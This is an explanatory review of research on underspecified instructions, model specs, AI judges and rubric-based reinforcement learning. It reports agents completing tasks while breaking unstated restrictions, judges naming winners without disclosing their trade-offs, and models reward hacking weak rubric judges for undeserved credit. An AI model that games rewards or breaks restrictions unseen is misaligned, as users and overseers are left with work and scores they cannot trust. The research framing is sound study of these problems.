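| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

A task counted as solved if the agent completed it at least once in three attempts. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking, so their selection explains part of the drop. Much of the drop comes from the need to find every gap in the instruction. An agent that finds each of four gaps 61% of the time will find all four in about 14% of attempts, and will do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to the 39.3% in the first row.

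An agent may also finish the job but break a rule that nobody mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks. Each task had one version with full instructions and six with something vague or missing. With full instructions, the agents finished the work in 77.0% of runs and did so without breaking the rules in 76.5%. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening protected files, the agents finished in 77.5% of runs and broke the restriction in every one of those. A user who checked only the finished work would not have noticed the violations.

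It is a little unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule it never saw, especially as the test made tempting forbidden tools available. A careful contractor might still have asked before using some of them, but the agents rarely did. Under three of the four *harnesses* (the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools), they asked a question in only about 9% to 11% of runs with a gap in the instructions, and in 27% under the fourth. Huang and colleagues did not answer these questions, but estimated how often the agents would have succeeded with full answers. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when a restriction was missing. A missing restriction, unlike a missing goal, gives an agent no reason to ask.

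Models usually don't ask for missing information, even when the gap is obvious. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed the thing being asked about from a set of questions and gave them to five models, which asked for clarification or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time.

A model can sometimes guess correctly what an incomplete request leaves out. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) gives the example "How is the stock performance today?", which a model can reasonably take to mean the S&P 500, the best-known index of American shares. GPT-4o got 33% of such requests right.

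A model can answer an incomplete instruction consistently, so asking it the same thing several times and comparing the answers won't reliably reveal a gap. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this with short programming exercises that lacked some information. The answers varied more on average than with complete instructions, but on 50% to 73% of the exercises, depending on the model and the version of the test, all ten of the model's programs followed the same reading and did the same thing.

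Training can make models ask more clarifying questions. An agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases. But in software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that results often levelled off or got worse as agents asked more, because some of the answers were irrelevant or unusable. Each question also takes the user's time, and answering dozens of them may take as much work as doing the task.

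### Testing the documents that describe how a model should behave

Some AI companies write long specifications of how their models should behave in general, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Developers use these documents in training, often by having AI judges check answers against them. According to *SpecEval* (2025), most leading developers have disclosed which uses they permit or forbid, but few have published detailed rules for how their models should behave.

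In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts and gaps in the Model Spec. They randomly paired values from a list of more than 3,000 and had language models write over 300,000 requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a company's board saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Helping with the task conflicts with giving the board sound advice. Twelve models answered the requests. One of them, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote a seven-point scale for each request, which the researchers used to rate automatically how far each answer favoured each value. In more than 70,000 cases, the answers differed substantially across most of the models.

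The researchers then had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five answers failed for 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and for 9.7% of the requests where the models disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. When they read such cases, they found principles that contradict one another. In other cases, very different answers all passed, so the Model Spec gave no guidance on which was best.

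The five models could also share a fault from training, or the judges could be misreading the document. The judges agreed only moderately (kappa 0.42), and if a single judge's objection fails an answer, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. The requests were also designed to cause trouble, so none of these figures measures how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use, and OpenAI has revised it since. Still, somebody has to choose between principles when they conflict, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that this gives considerable discretion to the people and programs that rank answers for training.

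### A task that English can state and a reward cannot

Reinforcement learning turns an instruction into numerical rewards, and some tasks can't be expressed that way. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the agent's current situation, what it does there and where it ends up, and not on anything it did earlier.

The paper's simplest example has two situations and two actions, which can be pictured as two rooms, each with a red and a green button. Pressing either button sends the agent to the other room. The task is "press a different colour in each room", so the agent can press red in the left room and green in the right, or the reverse.

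Let the rewards be a and b for red and green in the left room, and c and d for red and green in the right room. Each trip through both rooms then earns:

| Left room | Right room | Wanted? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Yes | a + d |
| Green | Red | Yes | b + c |
| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Green | Green | No | b + d |

The rewards for the two wanted behaviours add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards for the two unwanted ones. If each wanted behaviour earns 10, the two unwanted ones also total 20, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. No choice of numbers makes both wanted behaviours score higher than both unwanted ones. The argument still holds if later rewards count for less, as they usually do in reinforcement learning, although the totals change.

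English states the task in one short sentence, so the limit lies in the reward. That limit disappears if the agent's situation includes the colour of the last button it pressed, because the reward can then be 1 for a change of colour and 0 otherwise. Abel and colleagues give another case, in which an agent on a grid may go in any direction but must keep to it. They assume a finite environment, behaviour without randomness and a fixed discount for later rewards, and they set aside how easily an agent would learn from the reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that they proved their point with counterexamples and did not work out in general which tasks a reward can express.

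An AI judge that reads a complete answer before scoring it avoids this problem, because it can see both button presses. The problem returns when an instruction covers several answers and the judge sees only one at a time. If a teacher asks for a different exercise for each pupil, a judge that sees only one exercise can't tell whether it repeats another.

### How much information a safe objective needs

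*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much an objective must convey about its designer's preferences for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. In the paper's model, the agent knows how the world works and picks the plan that scores highest on its objective, which is only a proxy for what the designer wants.

They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts at random falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal may rearrange the world to suit it. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the average results of these two. To stay above the threshold, they prove, the objective must satisfy

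information about the designer's preferences ≥ D / p

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might be in and taken for the most achievable outcome. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. It is

D = V log₂(V / b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V) / (1 − b))

where V is the safety threshold and b is roughly the value the designer can expect from an agent pursuing a random goal, with a small allowance for chance. If V is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The division by p is there because the agent may be unable to bring about any particular safe outcome, so the objective has to cover many alternatives. If p is one in a million, the objective needs 4 million bits, about as much as the plain text of a novel. If p is one in a trillion, it needs 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure would be far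 higher still, because an "outcome" in their sense is a complete record of everything the agent goes on to observe.

The argument rests mostly on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one gives no information about another. But someone who knows that a blackout in Leeds is bad can infer that one in York is bad too. A second theorem lets outcomes within a group share a value, but the groups' values are still independent of one another. An ordinary instruction such as "Keep the power on", by contrast, rules out many kinds of bad outcome at once because they have something in common. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

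They also assume that the designer fixes the objective at the start and that only outcomes count. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that asks questions as it goes, or one that the designer can correct, and they recommend work on both. A third theorem shows that even an objective with very little information can be better than no information if the agent pursues it weakly enough. Many developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point for a similar reason. None of this is specific to words, since the bound applies equally to objectives learned from data.

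### Is a complete definition of harm impossible?

A more sweeping claim comes from Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, who argues that no specification can ever capture harm completely. The central theorem is

I(O; S) < H(O)

H(O) is the entropy of harm, the average information needed to tell whether a case is harmful. If a quarter of cases are harmful, H(O) is about 0.81 bits per case. I(O; S) is how much of that information the specification S supplies. According to the theorem, the specification always supplies less than H(O) if harm is "external" to it.

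The proof does not establish this. Young reasons that because harm is external, it contains information the specification lacks, so the specification cannot be complete. But this assumes the conclusion, because it takes "external" to mean that the specification is missing something. If "external" only means existing independently of the description, the theorem is false. The position of the pieces on a chessboard exists independently of the written record of the game, yet the record captures it completely. Information theory guarantees only that I(O; S) is no greater than H(O), and Young himself writes "less than or equal to" when he describes how to test the claim.

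Another problem with his test is that it estimates the entropy of harm from how much people disagree about which cases are harmful. If there is a true answer, their disagreement measures their uncertainty about it, not the entropy of the answer. Even if the theorem held, the gap could be too small to matter.

Young's examples are more persuasive than the proof. A hospital told to "minimise harm" might treat five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, and the instruction does not specify which. The ambiguity is real, but the hospital can settle it by adopting a rule for such cases. People may object to which patients the rule favours, but not to a lack of clarity.

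### Pointing to a standard instead of defining it

The best reply to these difficulties is that an instruction can refer to a standard the reader already knows instead of spelling it all out. "Put the references in Chicago style" refers to a manual of about a thousand pages, and a language model has learned a great many such standards. The information bound proved by Marklund and colleagues does not rule this out, because it applies to all the information in the objective, whatever its source, and most of that could come from what the model learned from human writing.

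Nay suggests that instructions refer to legal standards. In his example, a client asks an AI adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it takes huge risks with her savings. Its designers change the goal to maximising the chance of having at least a comfortable minimum, and the next client ends up with investments that are valuable on paper but that she can't sell without sharply lowering their price. Nay would tell the adviser to act as a *fiduciary*, the legal term for someone who must put a client's interests first. Courts have already applied that duty to many situations that a client would never think to list.

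To see whether models knew the standard, Nay tested them on thousands of questions drawn from American court opinions. OpenAI's newest model in January 2023 scored 78%, and one from 2020 scored 27%. Those scores are long out of date, and recognising a breach of duty in a judge's summary is easier than avoiding one while managing money. Anthropic relies on pointing for something much broader. It says in its January 2026 constitution that it generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they ordinarily mean.

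Pointing to a standard works best when it is widely used and well documented, which may be why the models Yang and colleagues tested guessed format requirements so much more often than conditional ones. It cannot supply facts that were never public. An agent can't learn from general standards of travel planning that this traveller uses a wheelchair, or from general knowledge which files a particular company has put off limits. The instruction must also pick out a single standard. "A good abstract" means one thing in a medical journal, where readers expect headings and numbers, and another in philosophy. Naming the journal or attaching an example narrows it down. Pointing to two conflicting standards doesn't resolve the conflict.

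A model that has picked up the wrong standard can still produce fluent, consistent work, so a few good-looking answers are weak evidence that it has the right one. If two readings of a standard agree on 95% of ordinary cases, a model that follows the wrong reading will still get 95 out of 100 right, and its five mistakes will look like carelessness. If a tester instead picks 20 cases on which the readings disagree, the model will get all 20 wrong.

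It is hard to think of the other way an instruction could be read. Giving the same instruction to several models can help, because it is often unclear in the cases where their answers differ. The people whose standard the instruction is meant to convey should then judge those cases without seeing the models' answers. If they agree with one another but not with the model, the instruction has failed to convey their standard, and adding a definition or a few examples may fix it. If they disagree with one another, the instruction never referred to a single standard. Someone then has to choose one, because otherwise the model and any AI judge that scores its work will each choose one without disclosing it.

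## Do AI judges apply written criteria as their authors meant them?

A rubric is also an instruction, so an AI judge can misread it or fill in its gaps, as it can with any other instruction. Developers still use AI judges because people can't score enough answers. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of professional work from ByteDance's Seed team, has 1,346 tasks with an average of 17 true-or-false criteria each. Scoring one model on all of them requires nearly 23,000 verdicts, which would take an expert about 380 hours at a minute each. An AI judge is much faster and cheaper, and it doesn't get tired or stricter during the day.

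In *Xpertbench*, experts also made the judge's work easier by dropping tasks whose success depended on personal preference and giving each criterion a weight from 1 to 10. A rubric with a criterion such as "helpful", or with no weights, leaves much more for the judge to decide.

### Checking a judge against people

To validate an AI judge, a developer usually has people score a sample of answers. When the scorers disagree, the majority verdict or the average becomes the *gold label*, which the developer treats as correct. If the judge matches enough of the gold labels, the developer lets it score the rest.

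To interpret how often a judge agrees with people, the developer also needs to know how often people agree with each other. A judge that agrees with two people on 75% of the answers is doing about as well as a person if they also agree with each other on 75%, but is making mistakes that they don't make if they agree on 95%.

Some answers also have more than one correct rating, which *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) calls rating indeterminacy. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on the culture it comes from. Two raters may disagree about whether an answer is helpful because one wants detail and the other brevity. Neither rater is mistaken, but scoring against a single gold label marks one of them wrong.

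This can lead a developer to choose the worse judge. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have one correct rating. The other 40 are long answers that could reasonably be called either helpful or unhelpful, and the raters, who had to pick one, mostly picked "unhelpful". Judge A rates all 60 clear answers correctly and neither favors nor penalizes length. Judge B gets ten of the clear answers wrong but penalizes long answers, as the raters did.

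| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 60 clear answers | 60 | 50 |
| Matches on the 40 open answers | 20 | 36 |
| Agreement with the gold labels | 80% | 86% |
| Ratings that a sensible person could defend | 100% | 90% |

Judge B scores highest in the validation even though it is the only judge that made real mistakes. The developer would have seen this if the raters had been able to mark every rating they would accept. Guerdan and colleagues also emphasise how researchers ask for ratings, and report that indeterminacy affects both which judge a developer selects and what the developer concludes about the systems that judge scores.

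### Judges that agree with one another but not with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely people agreed with each other and with AI judges. Three people and five AI judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each of 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life. They used three rubrics: *task quality* (whether the answer meets the task's checkable requirements), *linguistic acceptability* (whether a native speaker would find it grammatical and natural) and *hallucinations* (whether it contains unsupported claims). The table gives the average correlation between the scores of two people, of a judge and a person, and of two judges.

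| Rubric | Two people | Judge and person | Judge–person as a share of person–person | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.42 | 88% | 0.53 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 58% | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.24 | 66% | 0.35 |

On task quality, replacing a person with an AI judge lowers agreement only a little. On the other two rubrics, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the AI judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. A developer who looked only at the last column might conclude that the judges were as reliable as human raters.

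Judges can agree with each other for the wrong reasons because they learned from similar text and had similar training. In a second set of answers, on health, the judges tended to reward medical completeness, while people cared more about whether the patient could afford the treatment and whether the answer was reassuring. When the judges chose the better of two such answers, agreement (kappa) was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. There is no figure for agreement between people on this set, so some of the gap may come from people disagreeing among themselves. Adding a line about affordability to the rubric could also have closed part of the gap.

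Judges are usually compared with the average of several people's scores, which can hide the problem. Averaging three people's scores cancels out some of their individual quirks, so the average is easier to predict than any one person's scores. On task quality, the judges' correlation is 0.42 with individual raters and 0.52 with the average of all three. Because the correlation between two people is only 0.47, the judges seem to outperform people. A fair test sets one person aside and compares both that person and the judge with the average of the other two. On this test, the best judge still slightly outperformed the person on task quality, but no judge did on the subjective rubrics.

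Adding more judges didn't solve the problem either. Mukherjee and colleagues report their results as angles, which can be converted to correlations. On task quality, the correlation was about 0.63 for a panel of all five judges and 0.55 for one person. On linguistic acceptability, it was about 0.38 for the panel and 0.43 for the person. By extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40. The remaining gap is small, and smaller still for hallucinations, but it is between a panel of judges and a single person.

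Showing a judge some answers that people had already scored worked better than training it on thousands of human scores. On the health advice, the correlation between a 24-billion-parameter model's scores and people's scores was 0.11. Showing the model up to three scored examples for each criterion raised the correlation to 0.18, while training it on 5,683 human scores raised it only to between 0.12 and 0.13. GPT-5.5 reached 0.12. The examples may have conveyed part of what the raters meant by "helpful" that the definition left out, though 0.18 is still very low. *Xpertbench* also gives its judge examples scored by experts.

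The contrast between objective and subjective rubrics rests on a single objective rubric. "Hallucinations" is also an odd rubric to class as subjective, since many unsupported claims can be checked. The judges had instructions to rely on general knowledge and not to browse, so some of the disagreement may come from missing facts. A judge might do better on that rubric with a search engine, but searching would help less in deciding whether a sentence in Odia sounds natural.

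### Verdicts that don't follow the answer

A judge may also fail to use the answer properly. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether answers met each criterion. The researchers then trained a second program to predict the verdict from the text of the criterion, without access to the conversation or the answer.

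The program's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a program that always makes the same guess gets 0.50. The program's ordinary accuracy of 83% to 90% is less impressive, because always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 78% to 89% of the time on the main set of conversations.

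Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most answers will probably pass "advises seeing a doctor", and few will pass "names the correct starting dose of a second-line drug". Being able to predict a verdict from the criterion therefore doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answer.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore changed the answer and kept the criterion the same. Another model wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Tossing a coin for each answer would give this result in 25% of pairs. In 17.8%, the judge failed the first and passed the second.

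They also kept the answer the same but reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for those by another. This test is less convincing because the judge mostly failed the answer on both versions, which can be correct. For example, an answer that doesn't mention a dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose".

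Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The test with paired answers takes few enough resources for a developer to repeat it on any judge before relying on its scores.

### Rubrics that don't settle who wins

A judge that scores every criterion correctly may still have no basis for choosing a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about getting to a university campus, which can be simplified to two criteria.

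| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions what the journey costs | 1 | 0 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 |

Let w be the weight on cost, which leaves 1 − w for brevity. The difference between the two totals is then

A's total − B's total = w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

A wins by 0.7 to 0.3 if w is 0.7, and B wins by the same margin if w is 0.3. A rubric that allows any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore doesn't settle who wins, because A's score minus B's can be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.4. If the rubric's author adds that cost must have a weight of at least 0.6, the difference is between +0.2 and +0.4, and A wins whatever the exact weight.

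Pan and colleagues consider a verdict supported only if the same answer wins under every weighting that the rubric allows. A judge that names a winner when the result depends on the weighting has added a trade-off of its own. They call this *silent value completion* when the judge's output doesn't mention the trade-off.

The first test was whether judges could follow a rule about conflicts without having to read or score the answers themselves. Six models received only the results of comparing two answers on five criteria. They had to name a winner if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and report a conflict if each answer was better on something. They were not allowed to weight the criteria or count which answer won more of them.

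With reasoning switched off, all six models handled every case without a conflict correctly. On 1,345 conflicts, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Many of these choices depended on the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the answers, GLM-4-9B, the worst of the six, picked the same position both times in 766 conflicts. But in 577 cases across the models, the judge chose the same answer in both orders, and it was always the one that won more criteria, so the models were applying the majority rule that the instructions banned.

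Reasoning before answering almost eliminated these errors. Three models that did so, including two from the first test, broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements of conflicts. A developer can also avoid the problem by having the judge score only the individual criteria and combining those scores with an ordinary program.

Better reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol 400 cases with a conflict, including the full text of the answers. When the instructions had an explicit rule for handling trade-offs, the model never named a winner. Without that rule, it named one in 176 cases, although its own scores showed a conflict in all of them. In 119 of those 176 cases, it didn't state what it had assumed. The two versions also required different output formats, which may account for part of the change.

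Many users want the judge to name a winner, and preferring the answer that meets more criteria is a reasonable way to choose one. But a reader who sees only the verdict will mistakenly think it came from the rubric.

### Different scores on the same criterion

A judge can also combine scores correctly but score the criteria differently from people. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of answers on which four human raters all saw the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. GPT-6.1-sol followed the explicit rule for combining scores, but still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements (each pair appeared in both orders), because it had scored the criteria differently from the raters and its scores showed no conflict.

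People also differ from one another in how they score the same criteria. Pan and colleagues removed the AI judge and applied their rule to human scores, using 2,707 comparisons for which the rule produced a winner. The result disagreed with a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when the rule used that rater's own scores on the criteria, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average scores of three other raters. Using one other rater instead of an average gave a similar gap. A judge that perfectly reproduced the average scores would therefore still disagree with an individual rater's choice in more than a quarter of these comparisons.

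The 0.6% may be artificially low, because people who have already chosen an answer may adjust their criteria scores to match. But the difference is so large that most of the disagreement is probably about what counts as helpful or truthful, rather than how much weight each should get. Specifying more exact weights would not resolve that disagreement.

### One reading of a contested word

Words like "helpful" allow several reasonable readings. A "novel" idea might be a new method or an old method applied to a new problem, and "harmful" speech might threaten someone's safety, feelings or reputation. A judge that returns a single score has to use one reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines *ambiguity collapse* as a model settling on one reading without the discussion people would normally have to work out the meaning.

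An author can remove the ambiguity in "harmful" by specifying that it means emotionally harmful, but the word is still *vague* because the definition doesn't set a threshold for how upsetting a post must be. If the form allows only "yes" or "no", the judge has to draw that line in every borderline case, and its answers look as definite there as they do in obvious cases.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues list nine risks, some of which affect individuals and others whole communities.

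| Risk | What may happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative closure | People stop thinking through what a word should mean. | Researchers let a model sort interview extracts that they would otherwise have argued over. |
| Pedagogical erosion | Learners lose practice in interpretation. | A tutoring chatbot gives the green light in *The Great Gatsby* one fixed meaning. |
| Displacement of interpretive authority | Developers end up settling questions that belong to accountable people. | A court asks a chatbot what a legal term ordinarily means. |
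| Epistemic narrowing | Other readings and borderline cases disappear from view. | An Iowa school district uses ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts". |
| Normative smuggling | A value judgement looks like a neutral finding. | A hiring tool ranks the most "qualified" people without saying what it counted. |
| Interpretive lock-in | An early reading becomes the standard one. | A model's labels for "toxic" posts become the correct answers in a dataset. |
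| Monoculture | Many systems settle on the same reading. | Products built on the same few models all apply it. |
| Breakdown of shared meaning | People use one word in different senses without noticing, or lose a vague term that had helped them cooperate. | A model explains "equality" differently to different users. |
| Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People become less willing to leave a question open. | People routinely ask a model to decide for them. |

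The argument is conceptual, and several of the risks are predictions. People also decide what ambiguous words mean, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. One model can apply its reading to an enormous number of cases, users often treat its answer as final, and its answer usually lacks the published reasoning and right of appeal that come with a court's interpretation.

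A company that moderates millions of posts could reply that it needs one reading of "harmful", and that its human moderators would each apply their own. A single written policy at least gives people something to challenge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose a reading to be useful. The company's reply answers part of their objection, provided the company publishes the reading the AI judge actually applies, including how it treats borderline cases.

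Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which several judge models applied rules from Anthropic's constitution to the same scenarios. The models disagreed on how a rule about humanity's benefit applied in 85% of the scenarios. The researchers who ran the experiment treated this as inconsistency and proposed tightening the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that several readings are defensible, and say they would be at least as worried if the models had all agreed, since that could create a false impression of consensus. Mukherjee and colleagues found that judge models can agree on a view that people don't share. But if both agreement and disagreement between models support the worry, comparing models can't test whether it is justified. Researchers would have to ask people which readings they would defend.

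### Tracing a bad verdict to the judge or the rubric

To find out where a disputed verdict went wrong, a developer can first recalculate it from the judge's own scores on the criteria. If the result differs, the judge combined the scores incorrectly, which a better model or an ordinary program can fix. If the result matches, the developer can have several people score the criteria independently. If they agree with one another but not with the judge, a stronger model, a clearer definition or some scored examples may help. If they disagree with one another, the rubric doesn't express a single standard that any model could recover.

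Evaluators can catch some of these problems without scoring everything by hand. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation system in which a model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post goes to the policy's writers, who may need to revise the policy. The method misses cases in which the model misreads every paraphrase in the same way, and models often respond consistently even when instructions are incomplete.

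The judge could also report when the rubric doesn't settle a case, so that a person can decide it. Pan and colleagues estimated how common such cases might be from 30,425 comparisons in which people scored two AI systems on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. In 78.0% of the comparisons, one system was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so there was no need to weight the criteria. Where people had also picked an overall winner, they chose the lower-scoring system only 0.9% of the time.

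Limiting each weight to between 0.2 and 0.4 settled another 2.5% of the comparisons. For example, if three criteria favour A and one favours B, A's three have a combined weight of at least 0.6, so A wins. People disagreed with 3.9% of these additional verdicts, a higher rate than for the verdicts reached without the weight limits.

A simple equal-weights rule named a winner far more often, in 26,710 comparisons. The limited weights did not support 2,222 of these verdicts, which made up 8% of the total but contained 54% of the cases where the rule picked the opposite winner from the person. A reviewer who was sent only those verdicts could correct more than half of such errors. But people scored the criteria here, and an AI judge that misread a criterion could report a clear winner and never send the case for review.

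## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a written rubric?

A rubric and judge that rank existing answers well can still make a bad reward, because training changes the answers. The model may learn to give better advice, or it may learn to add padding that a careless judge accepts and the rubric doesn't penalise.

### Adding up the criteria

The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the training judge accepts:

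reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and s is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. If a criterion describes a fault, the answer can earn the criterion's weight by avoiding the fault. Suppose a parent asks about a newborn with a fever, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
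| Says that the baby must see a doctor at once | 5 | Met | Missed |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | Missed | Met |
| Lists signs of dehydration | 2 | Missed | Met |
| Reminds the parent to offer fluids | 1 | Missed | Met |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Answer A has the one piece of advice that matters and Answer B has everything else, but both score 5 out of 10. Raising the first criterion's weight to 6 would break the tie. But a longer rubric would have more minor criteria to make up the difference, and the medical rubrics in recent experiments average about 30 criteria. The weights do at least make explicit a trade-off that a judge might otherwise make without stating it.

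The formula also doesn't account for how hard each criterion is to meet. Suppose the model recognises the emergency 30% of the time, and a lot of training would raise this to 50%. That would add 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to its average reward. If it has never mentioned the three minor points, mentioning them in every answer would add 0.5 and require almost no medical judgement.

### The gains that made rubrics popular

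Two papers from 2025 did much to spread the method. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to medical and scientific questions that have no answer key. Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues wrote a checklist for each instruction and stated their main finding in the title, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*.

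Later researchers have also found gains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which is mostly about what goes wrong, used the standard weighted sum to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, separately for each subject. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench (writing tasks) | 49.2 | 64.6 |
| ResearchQA (questions about research) | 51.8 | 62.9 |
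| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 26.1 | 31.9 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions with an answer key) | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions with an answer key) | 65.2 | 62.6 |

The two largest gains are on tests that AI judges score against written criteria, as in training. Of the two tests with answer keys, the score rose on GPQA-Diamond and fell on the other. The GPQA-Diamond score ranged from 39.4 to 48.0 across the three runs, so that gain could be chance. The table shows that rubric training raises rubric scores, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers are better.

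### A weak judge checked by three stronger ones

Gunjal and two of her co-authors later worked on a study at Scale AI, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), that tested how much of the improvement was real. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they did one run with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger and more expensive judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

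A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the answers using the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge matched the panel's majority verdict on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge matched it on 92% of both.

Mahmoud and colleagues define the *exploitation rate* as the share of newly earned credit that is undeserved. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the training judge accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. If the newly accepted criteria have a total weight of 40 and all three judges reject criteria with a total weight of 26, the rate is 65%.

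| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rise in undeserved credit under the weak judge is more informative than its level, because a judge that makes random mistakes will wrongly accept some criteria at every check. The true rate of undeserved credit is probably higher than these figures, since approval from a single panel judge was enough to count a criterion as met.

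Training with the weak judge helped at first. The medical model's score on HealthBench, graded by another AI judge, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. The weak judge's own scores kept rising to the end, so a developer watching only those would not have known when to stop. Goel and colleagues found a similar divergence between judges when they used rubrics to train a model to write research plans.

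Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave the answers higher scores, but the exploitation rate still rose by about 25 points.

Checking the weak judge against human experts before training would have given little warning. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had marked, it was only three to seven points out of 100 behind the panel members, a gap that seems acceptable for a much cheaper judge. But those answers came from models that had not trained against the weak judge.

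Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. The model writes answers while it can see the rubric. A program then measures the probability the same model assigns to those answers when it can't see the rubric. This probability should rise as long as the model is learning to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In all four runs, the probability peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

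### Three kinds of judging error

The judges had clear instructions to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, but they often accepted criteria that were not fully met. To see why, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge had accepted a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described each mistake in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions.

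One medical criterion requires the answer to state that plasma increases more than red blood cells during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The last column shows how a judge could make each kind of error with this criterion.

| Error | Share of cases | What the judge might wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
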